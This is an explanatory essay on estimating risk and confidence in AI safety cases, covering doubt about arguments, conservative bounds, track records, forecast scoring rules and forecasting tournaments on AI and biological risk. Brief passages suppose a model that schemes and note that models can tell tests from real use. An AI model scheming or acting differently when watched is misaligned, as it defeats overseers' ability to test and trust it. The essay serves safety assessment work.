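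One reason to expect fat tails in AI forecasts is that a discovery could suddenly speed up progress. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the present trend continues and a 5% chance that someone finds a much better training method, in which case the developer should expect four doublings instead of one and a half. The model would then have an even chance of crossing the threshold. The overall risk of crossing is about 3%, and four-fifths of it comes from the 5% case.

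A result can fall far outside the range that experts predicted, as it did in the United States' Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954. The bomb's designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. Doubling the top of the predicted range would just have covered the error, but the designers could not have learned from their model that they needed that margin.

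Margins also work better for some systems than for others. An engineer who builds a bridge to carry more than its heaviest expected load can be confident that it will carry lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this reasoning requires an identifiable kind of stress and a system that responds to it smoothly. Software usually has neither, since a rare combination of ordinary inputs can make it fail. AI seems to fall in between. A time horizon is something like a load, so a margin measured in doublings makes sense, but it is hard to say what a margin in honesty would be. Providers who keep the margin that the EU Code requires will have to decide for themselves how to define it.

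### Doubt about the argument itself

A wider margin helps if the developer's numbers are off, but its reasoning may also be wrong. Ord and colleagues ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They answer that the report has given the probability on condition that its argument is sound. To get the probability of the catastrophe, the reader has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

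P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a safety case claims a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, and a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that its argument is unsound and a 10% chance of harm if it is. The probability that the argument is sound and harm still occurs is 0.0001 × 0.99, or 0.000099. The probability that the argument is unsound and harm occurs is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The total risk is about 1 in 900, eleven times the claimed risk.

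Nearly all of this risk comes from the second term, so the developer gains little by improving the first term. If it did enough work to claim a risk of one in a million, the overall risk would fall only to about 1 in 1,000. If it had the argument checked instead, and the reviewer's doubt fell from 1% to 0.1%, the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 5,000. Buhl and colleagues wrote a hypothetical safety case with a target yearly risk below one in ten million. With a 10% chance of harm if the argument is unsound, meeting that target would require the reviewer's doubt to be below one in a million, and no reviewer could honestly report so little doubt about an argument of that kind.

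Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful work contains mistakes. One study of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistakes can be in the calculation, the model or the background theory. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of its theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In an AI safety case, the corresponding mistakes might be an error in a spreadsheet, a threat model that leaves out a route to harm, and a false belief about what training does to a model.

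One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Some people feared it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk estimate.

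The argument for the collider's safety had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people would observe a surviving planet however dangerous such collisions were, because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed one. They corrected the argument and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held. The example supports both halves of the formula. Expert safety arguments can contain serious flaws, but a flaw doesn't usually mean that the harm will happen.

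When the claimed risk is moderate, a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but when the claim is one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher. Ord and colleagues say that independent arguments shrink the doubt about flaws, in reply to the objection that this doubt never disappears and so no argument could ever be good enough. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, their paper's main test case, made three arguments about black holes, with each later one relevant only if those before it fail. The first was that any black holes the collider made would quickly evaporate. The second was that stable black holes from the collider could be dangerous while those from natural collisions were harmless only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which black holes that don't evaporate probably couldn't do. The third was that even stable black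 holes without a charge would grow too slowly to matter, because faster-growing ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability of harm if the argument is unsound. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, avoid estimating it by assuming the worst. Suppose an expert has a doubt of x about the claim that a system fails on fewer than a fraction y of the occasions when someone relies on it. In the worst case, the system fails at the rate y if the claim is true, and every time if it is false. The overall probability of failure is then at most

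y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

If the claimed failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and there is a 1% doubt about that claim, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 1 in 99. The doubt matters as much as the failure rate, and in practice it is usually much larger. To treat a rate of 1 in 1,000 as certain, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim of 1 in 10,000.

Bishop and colleagues consider this too conservative to be useful alone, but the bound improves quickly as the system runs without failing. An expert who starts with 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 2,000 can at first rely only on a bound of about 1 in 95. After 50 uses without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,750. It never falls below 1 in 2,000, because the expert has stated no belief about lower rates.

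This works only if the trials resemble real use and somebody notices every failure. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI because models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and a developer may never learn that someone used its model to plan a crime.

A safety case can tolerate more error in one prediction if other parts of the system make up for it, as happened when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software meant to shut the reactor down in an emergency had to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system was more reliable than the safety case had assumed. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later testing supported it.

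Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply similar reasoning to new aircraft. Suppose regulators are 99% confident that a new type will crash on fewer than one flight in a billion, and are sure that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong. The risk on an early flight could be as high as about 1 in 100,000. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the official assessment was badly wrong, and recommend introducing new systems in small numbers. An AI developer can do the same by giving a model to a few users first, which will reveal common failures quickly, but they may not include anyone who wants to attack a power grid.

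### What a good record can prove

Reviewers will naturally look at how a developer's earlier forecasts turned out. If the true failure rate is r and the forecasts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n forecasts is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a forecasting method succeeds n times in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n for large n. After 100 successes, the limit is about 3%. After six, it is about 39% (3/n gives 50%, but is inaccurate for small n). Six successful forecasts in a row are therefore consistent with a method that fails more than a third of the time.

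A developer would need 59 successful forecasts with no failures to show that the failure rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. At two forecasts a year, making 59 would take about thirty years.

A short record is also weak evidence of whether a forecaster is good or bad. A developer whose upper limits fail 5% of the time, as intended, has a 74% chance of six successes in a row, compared with 26% for a developer whose limits fail 20% of the time. After six successes, a reviewer who initially thought the two equally likely should be about 74% sure that the developer is the better one.

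Even a longer record leaves considerable uncertainty about how often scores will exceed the forecast limit. In the earlier example, the developer made forty forecasts of its hacking scores, and the score exceeded the 5% upper limit twice. That matches the intended rate, but the record is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

These calculations assume that the forecasts are independent, but AI forecasts generally aren't. If a developer makes six forecasts in two years by extending the same trend line, all six will succeed while the trend lasts. Together they might provide only as much evidence as two independent forecasts, in which case the upper limit is 78%.

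Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded that a program that has run for a certain time without failing has a 50% chance of running for at least as long again, if nothing else is known about it. Some aircraft systems must suffer no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testers with no other information would need a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance that the software would run for another billion hours without failing.

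A company's record with its earlier products doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After six successes, there is still a 1 in 8 chance that the next product will fall short. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The same is true of AI models, particularly since developers release new ones because they can do things the old ones could not.

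Anyone who is very confident in a safety claim must therefore have got most of that confidence from something other than the record, perhaps from understanding how the system works or from a design that limits the damage if the forecast fails. Otherwise, they were already confident before they considered the record, and it added little to their confidence.

### Confidence in AI safety cases

A real safety case has many parts, and the doubts about them add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a small piece of one, expanding the part about new kinds of attack in the safety case template for cyberattacks by Goemans and colleagues. This fragment claims that the developer would detect a new AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and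 one to shut the model down. For the claim to hold, seven things have to be true, including supporting assumptions such as that no time is lost between these steps.

Barrett and colleagues combined the confidence in each part of the safety case fragment in two ways. They multiplied the probabilities, which is correct if the parts are independent. They also added up the doubts and subtracted the total from 100%, which gives a minimum for the overall confidence. By either method, 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in every part. With invented figures of between 60% and 90% for each part, multiplying gave less than 20% for the whole, and adding the doubts gave a minimum of zero.

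A complete case would have many more parts. If fifty parts were all necessary, a developer would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. With 99% confidence in each, overall confidence would be only about 60%. Developers can rarely justify even 99% confidence in a prediction about how attackers or staff will behave.

The result is somewhat too pessimistic. Both methods penalise thoroughness, because splitting a claim into ten carefully justified steps produces less confidence than simply asserting it. They also assume that every part is necessary, although a good case has backup arguments. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The risk of disaster can also be lower than the doubt about the argument, because harm doesn't always follow when an argument fails. If there is a 10% chance of harm when it fails, 5% doubt adds a risk of 0.5%, which may still be far too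 high.

They also suggest that developers could make weaker claims. A developer may have little confidence that its model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", but much more confidence that the chance of an attack costing over a billion euros is below 2%. The weaker claim can tolerate more error, and it shows the decision maker how much risk remains.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, similarly ask for separate judgements of how safe a system is and how confident the assessor can be. They argue that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that developers cannot get it by applying the same methods with more effort. Testing an AI model from the outside gives "very low confidence". They recommend adding a guard, a simpler system that engineers can understand thoroughly, to check what the model does. The safety case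 then depends mainly on the guard, so it can tolerate larger errors in predictions about the model.

### Conservative margins and best estimates

Other industries disagree about whether safety analysts should assume the worst or try to be realistic. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compared five of these industries and found that all of them mix the two approaches.

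Nuclear regulators require a conservative analysis. Engineers assume that a severe accident, such as a break in a main cooling pipe, happens at the same moment as the most important safety system fails, and check that the fuel stays below a fixed temperature. The plant passes or fails, and the engineers don't have to estimate how likely the accident is. The industry also makes best estimates, using realistic failure rates for thousands of possible sequences of events. These estimates became much more influential after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where several equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that engineers had struggled to predict with the conservative method.

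SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, does not accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. Banks do rely on such estimates, and commonly report "value at risk", for example the loss that a portfolio will exceed on only 5% of days. This figure doesn't show how bad those days will be, so banks also calculate the average loss on them. A forecast's upper limit has the same weakness. If a developer says there is a 5% chance that its model will score above 44%, the reviewer still doesn't know whether a score above that limit would be 46% or 80%.

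Conservative assumptions are a good way to handle a known uncertainty, but they don't protect against something the analyst has left out. The designers of Castle Bravo could have made every number in their model more cautious and still have missed the lithium-7 reaction. Conservative assumptions also make the cost-loss rule hard to apply, because if analysts exaggerate every risk by an unknown amount, the decision maker can't tell which precautions are worth their cost.

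Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to use both methods, with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. They concede that nobody can provide such guarantees for current models, because nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might cause harm or prove that it will stay within set limits. Until that changes, developers will have to rely largely on best estimates, so doubt about the argument matters more than it does for a reactor.

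### Will companies meet the standard?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases, which establish a very low risk of catastrophe, for AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. They think this is especially unlikely if such AI arrives within a few years.

Suppose a company wants to keep its total risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 0.25%. It studies its model carefully, gets encouraging results, and concludes that there is only a 3% chance that the model is scheming. It would still need another argument, perhaps based on monitoring, that cuts the risk by a factor of twelve. It would also have to stop the most capable governments from stealing the model, which could require security far beyond what companies have today.

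The other part concerns incentives. A company that waited until it could make such a case might wait for years and would lose its place among the leading developers. Its leaders might also believe they are more careful than their competitors and conclude that stopping would make the world less safe.

Earlier AI systems might speed up the research enough to change this, but the company would then need good reason to trust their work. Companies sometimes stop, as OpenAI did when it paused a large training run in August 2026, but pausing to deal with a specific problem is a much smaller sacrifice than waiting indefinitely. The doubts about feasibility seem stronger than the predictions about what companies will do, because a law or an agreement between companies could change their incentives.

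If a company is likely to go ahead anyway, it should at least publish an honest estimate of the risk. A safety case that fails to show the risk is as low as 0.25% could still show that it is closer to 1% than 20%, and identify the safeguard that would reduce it most.

### The charge of false precision

Many safety engineers distrust calculations like these. Barrett and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of quantifying confidence in safety cases and only one had a positive opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a complicated body of evidence to a single figure. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposed methods for quantifying confidence and found that they sometimes gave implausible results, and that their inventors had mostly illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who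 devised the method that Barrett and colleagues used, advise using its results to compare arguments, not as true probabilities.

The critics are right that a figure such as "1% doubt" is usually a guess. Very small numbers deserve the most suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who helped analyse the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that somebody has made a mistake is far larger. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) writes that costly analyses claiming very low accident rates are "so often wrong", though he does not attribute this to wickedness.

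But this is a reason to include the doubt. A developer that reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 without giving the chance that this figure is wrong has in effect set that chance at zero, which is the least defensible guess. A developer that calls the risk "very low" instead of giving a number still has to decide whether to release the model, and its decision will be reasonable for some probabilities and unreasonable for others.

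A reviewer can also use ranges. In the earlier example, suppose the chance that the argument is unsound is between 0.1% and 5%, and the chance of harm if it is unsound is between 1% and 50%. The overall risk is then between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 40. Whichever figures in those ranges are right, the case fails if the objective is to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 and passes if the objective is 1 in 20. If the objective is 1 in 1,000, the reviewer can't decide yet and should find out more about whichever estimate affects the overall risk most.

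Expressing doubt as a number carries a risk that expressing it in words doesn't, because a developer can choose the figure that gives it the answer it wants. A reviewer should ask where the figure came from, and preferably get a second estimate from someone who didn't help write the case. If the developer's estimate is 0.1% and the outsider's is 5%, the reason they disagree is probably more useful than either number.

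## How the accuracy of AI risk forecasts is scored

Researchers have good methods for checking which of two forecasters has been right more often about elections, sport or the weather, but these methods reveal very little about forecasts of the rare disasters that safety cases are mostly meant to rule out. They are therefore little help when a developer puts the risk of such a disaster at 0.1% and an outsider puts it at 5%.

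### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

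The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

Logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, where lower scores are better, an 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. A forecaster who assigns an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, which no later success can offset.

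Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) calls this property critically important because it encourages honest and careful forecasts. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and therefore best, only when p equals q.

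Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If an evaluator averaged the unsquared gaps instead, a developer who believed a harm had a 5% chance would expect the best score from reporting 0%, and the same would be true of every other harm it considered unlikely.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't.

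A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between events that will happen and events that won't, or the reverse. Suppose 10 of 100 possible events happen. Someone who gives every event a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the events apart. Someone who gives 60% to each of the ten that happen and 40% to the rest tells them apart perfectly but is badly calibrated. The first forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.16 (lower is better), although anyone who noticed the second one's pattern could use it to predict every event. A developer needs discrimination to decide which of its models to hold back, and calibration to compare a risk with a fixed limit.

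Forecasters differ a lot in discrimination. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The study found that superforecasters could discriminate between events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. By July 2026, AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on one evolving set of questions.

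Large groups of people can be very well calibrated. In October 2026, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and two doctoral students published a study of about a million resolved questions from the prediction platforms Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Its main finding was that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time (quoted in Tabarrok, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, 2026).

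That average hides some errors that matter here. According to Avi Blizovsky's *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (2026), a report on the Israeli science site Hayadan, the platforms' probabilities were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. In an interview with Globes, *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, Gilead said that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration. An excellent record on football is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon.

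### Why rare harms are hard to score

Suppose Ines and Tom both estimate the probability of each of 100 possible disasters. Ines says 1% every time and Tom says 0.01%. One of the disasters happens.

Ines's and Tom's Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.0099 and 0.0100, even though their risk estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Nearly all of each score comes from the one disaster, which both thought very unlikely. Ines's error there was 0.99 and Tom's was 0.9999, and the squares of those numbers are almost the same. The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters clearly, at 0.056 for Ines and 0.092 for Tom, because it depends on the ratio between their probabilities. Halving the probability of an event that then happens adds the same penalty whether it falls from 80% to 40% or from 1% to 0.5%.

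The less useful forecaster can even get the better Brier score. If one disaster happens in 300 questions, the observed rate is 0.33%, which is a third of Ines's estimate of 1% and 33 times Tom's estimate of 0.01%. Tom still gets the better Brier score because his estimate is closer in percentage points. But if the true risk is 0.33% and a safety case requires it to be below 0.1%, Tom's estimate would lead a developer to release a model that it should hold back, while Ines's would not.

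The Brier score gives developers little incentive to report small risks honestly. A developer that believes a risk is 1% but reports 0.01% worsens its expected score by only about 0.0001 per question.

The logarithmic score does better, but only if at least one disaster happens. If Ines is right and each disaster has a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 happens, and then Tom wins on both scores. By the earlier rule for track records, cutting that 37% to 5% would take about 300 independent questions, or about 30,000 if the risk is 1 in 10,000. Nobody has nearly that many resolved questions about severe harms from AI.

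### The forecaster's dilemma

Because disasters are rare, people tend to ask who predicted the ones that happened. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it.

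Lerch and colleagues show why this is a bad way to judge forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. The uninformed forecaster knows only the long-run average. The extremist knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast. Lower numbers in the table are better.

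| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 0.575 |

The extremist, whose forecasts are always too high, scores by far the worst over all outcomes but the best over the highest 5%. Chance pushed most of those outcomes up, so they land closer to a forecast that is too high. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who expects to be evaluated only after a disaster does well to predict disaster every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that the forecaster faces no penalty for exaggerating in the meantime, since nobody checks the forecasts when no disaster follows.

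The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the random part of the outcome small enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even when only extreme cases were counted. Harm from AI is presumably hard to predict. If a model contributes to a catastrophe next year, journalists will find people who have predicted one every year since 2023. Some of them may have had good reasons, but we can't tell from a single event which ones did.

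An evaluator who cares mostly about extreme outcomes can't give those outcomes more weight, because the forecast score would no longer be proper and forecasters would do best by exaggerating the chance of extremes. Threshold-weighted scores avoid this by weighting the questions instead of the outcomes. In the earlier hacking example, the safety case needed the July score to stay below 50%. An evaluator could ask for the probabilities that it would exceed 50%, 60% and 70%, and add up the squared errors whatever the July score turned out to be.

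Suppose a careful forecaster gives probabilities of 5%, 2% and 1%, and an alarmist gives 40%, 30% and 20%. If the model scores 65%, the alarmist's forecast score is 0.89 and the careful forecaster's is 1.86, where lower is better. If the model scores 40%, the careful forecaster gets 0.003 and the alarmist gets 0.29. Over twenty such forecasts, with one model result of 65% and the rest at 40%, the careful forecaster averages about 0.10 and the alarmist about 0.32, but an evaluator who looked only at the 65% result would have picked the alarmist.

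These scores reveal exaggeration but can't make up for missing data. In the table, the perfect forecaster beats the uninformed one by only 0.001. Lerch and colleagues tested how reliably different scores could identify the better of two forecasts. The threshold-weighted scores generally did no better than the ordinary logarithmic score, even when the evaluator was interested in the extremes.

A similar mistake affects forecasts of when something will happen. Suppose forecasters in 2025 estimate how likely each of fifty AI milestones is to happen by 2030. In 2026, an evaluator scores only the questions that already have an answer. These are all milestones that happened early, so the forecasts look too low even if they were accurate. Lehmann (2025) demonstrated this in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* with a simulated forecaster who knew the exact probability of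 every event but still appeared to underestimate the probabilities.

He then looked at real data from Metaculus, where only 35 of 2,018 resolved events had happened but still had their deadlines ahead when he collected the data. Including those 35 raised the rate at which events happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The remedy is to leave out such questions until their deadlines pass, or to ask for a probability for each year from the start.

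### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test so far of forecasts about AI catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to make forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed groups, revising as they went. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

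The organisers couldn't reward anyone for being right about the year 2100, so for the long-range questions they paid people for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It has worked in some settings where researchers could check the results, but it gives people a reason to shift their forecasts towards an error they expect others to make.

*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the organisers hoped the groups of forecasters would converge on good estimates, but the groups did not. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

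When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These included how well language models would do on three tests, MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a broad exam of academic knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and when AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

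| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Olympiad result is the kind of early arrival that Lehmann warns about. All four results stem from the rapid improvement of language models, so they amount to fewer than four independent failures. But the same error had appeared in a smaller experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises that experiment, in which progress on tests such as MATH fell in the extreme upper range of what experts and superforecasters had predicted. In the second year, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters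 still predicted too little progress.

The participants were too optimistic about carbon removal, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

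Individually, the forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such formulas do well on those. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical member's forecasts, and it may have beaten the no-change formula, though not the trend formula.

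The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. If the best short-run forecasters had agreed about the long run, that would have been a reason to prefer their estimate, but the institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

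The 38 questions, many of them easy, can't rank forecasters precisely, and noise in the ranking would hide a modest correlation, so this result doesn't mean that skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI progress, but that doesn't vindicate their higher risk estimates, because someone can foresee that models will become very capable and still be wrong about whether that leads to extinction. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

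### Biological risk

The extinction questions go directly from AI progress to the final harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, covers a step in between. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that language models had passed various tests.

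The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post on the thresholds for such abilities.

Most participants expected models to match the top team only after 2030. The institute and the testing organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. A safety case that relied on the median date would have placed this capability about five years too late.

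The effect on the risk estimate is less clear. The experts' conditional forecast now implies a risk of 1.5%, five times their original estimate. But no one has tested that forecast, and some experts would probably have revised it on learning how early a model passed the test. They may have been imagining a 2030 model with many other abilities that o3 lacked.

A trial by the nonprofit Active Site suggests that forecasters overestimated how much a language model could help a beginner. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to try tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters had predicted about how many novices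 would complete all three core tasks.

The median forecast was 12% without language models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2% respectively, probably five people and four people. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%. The superforecasters had been worse than experts at predicting test scores, but they were better at predicting how much the models would help real people. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from the models, but the true rate for the group with language models is very unlikely to be close to 27%.

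Models passed the written test years before most people who study AI risk expected, but helped novices with laboratory work less than they expected. These were opposite errors about consecutive steps in the same argument, so the experts would seem too relaxed if an evaluator scored only the first forecast, and too worried if the evaluator scored only the second. A safety case about biological weapons needs the second kind of forecast more, because what matters is whether someone succeeds in making the weapon. That kind of forecast is also harder to keep up to date, because a trial takes months and these results describe models that developers have since replaced.

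After the forecasters learned the result, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimated probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A developer can use the biorisk study's estimate of how much safeguards reduce risk, even without knowing the exact risk. Experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, and at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The ratio between these figures could be about right even if both are several times too high.

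### The expert panel

A one-time tournament gives evaluators only one chance to see how forecasters respond to surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public each month for three years.

Its early results resemble the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026. Before the survey closed, AI systems had nearly reached the panel's median forecast for time horizons at the end of the year. The survey also repeated a 2025 question about how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both years, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from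 7.50 to 7.89. One upward revision is not a sign of error, but if forecasters keep revising upward, they should have expected this and raised their forecasts sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the next survey, from May and June 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert's probabilities depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

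| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A few years without a catastrophe would hardly test these figures, but the panel's forecasts of lesser harms are easier to test. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives a chance of roughly 16% to 18% by 2031, which is high enough that the result will be some evidence for or against the forecasters, although it will be only one data point.

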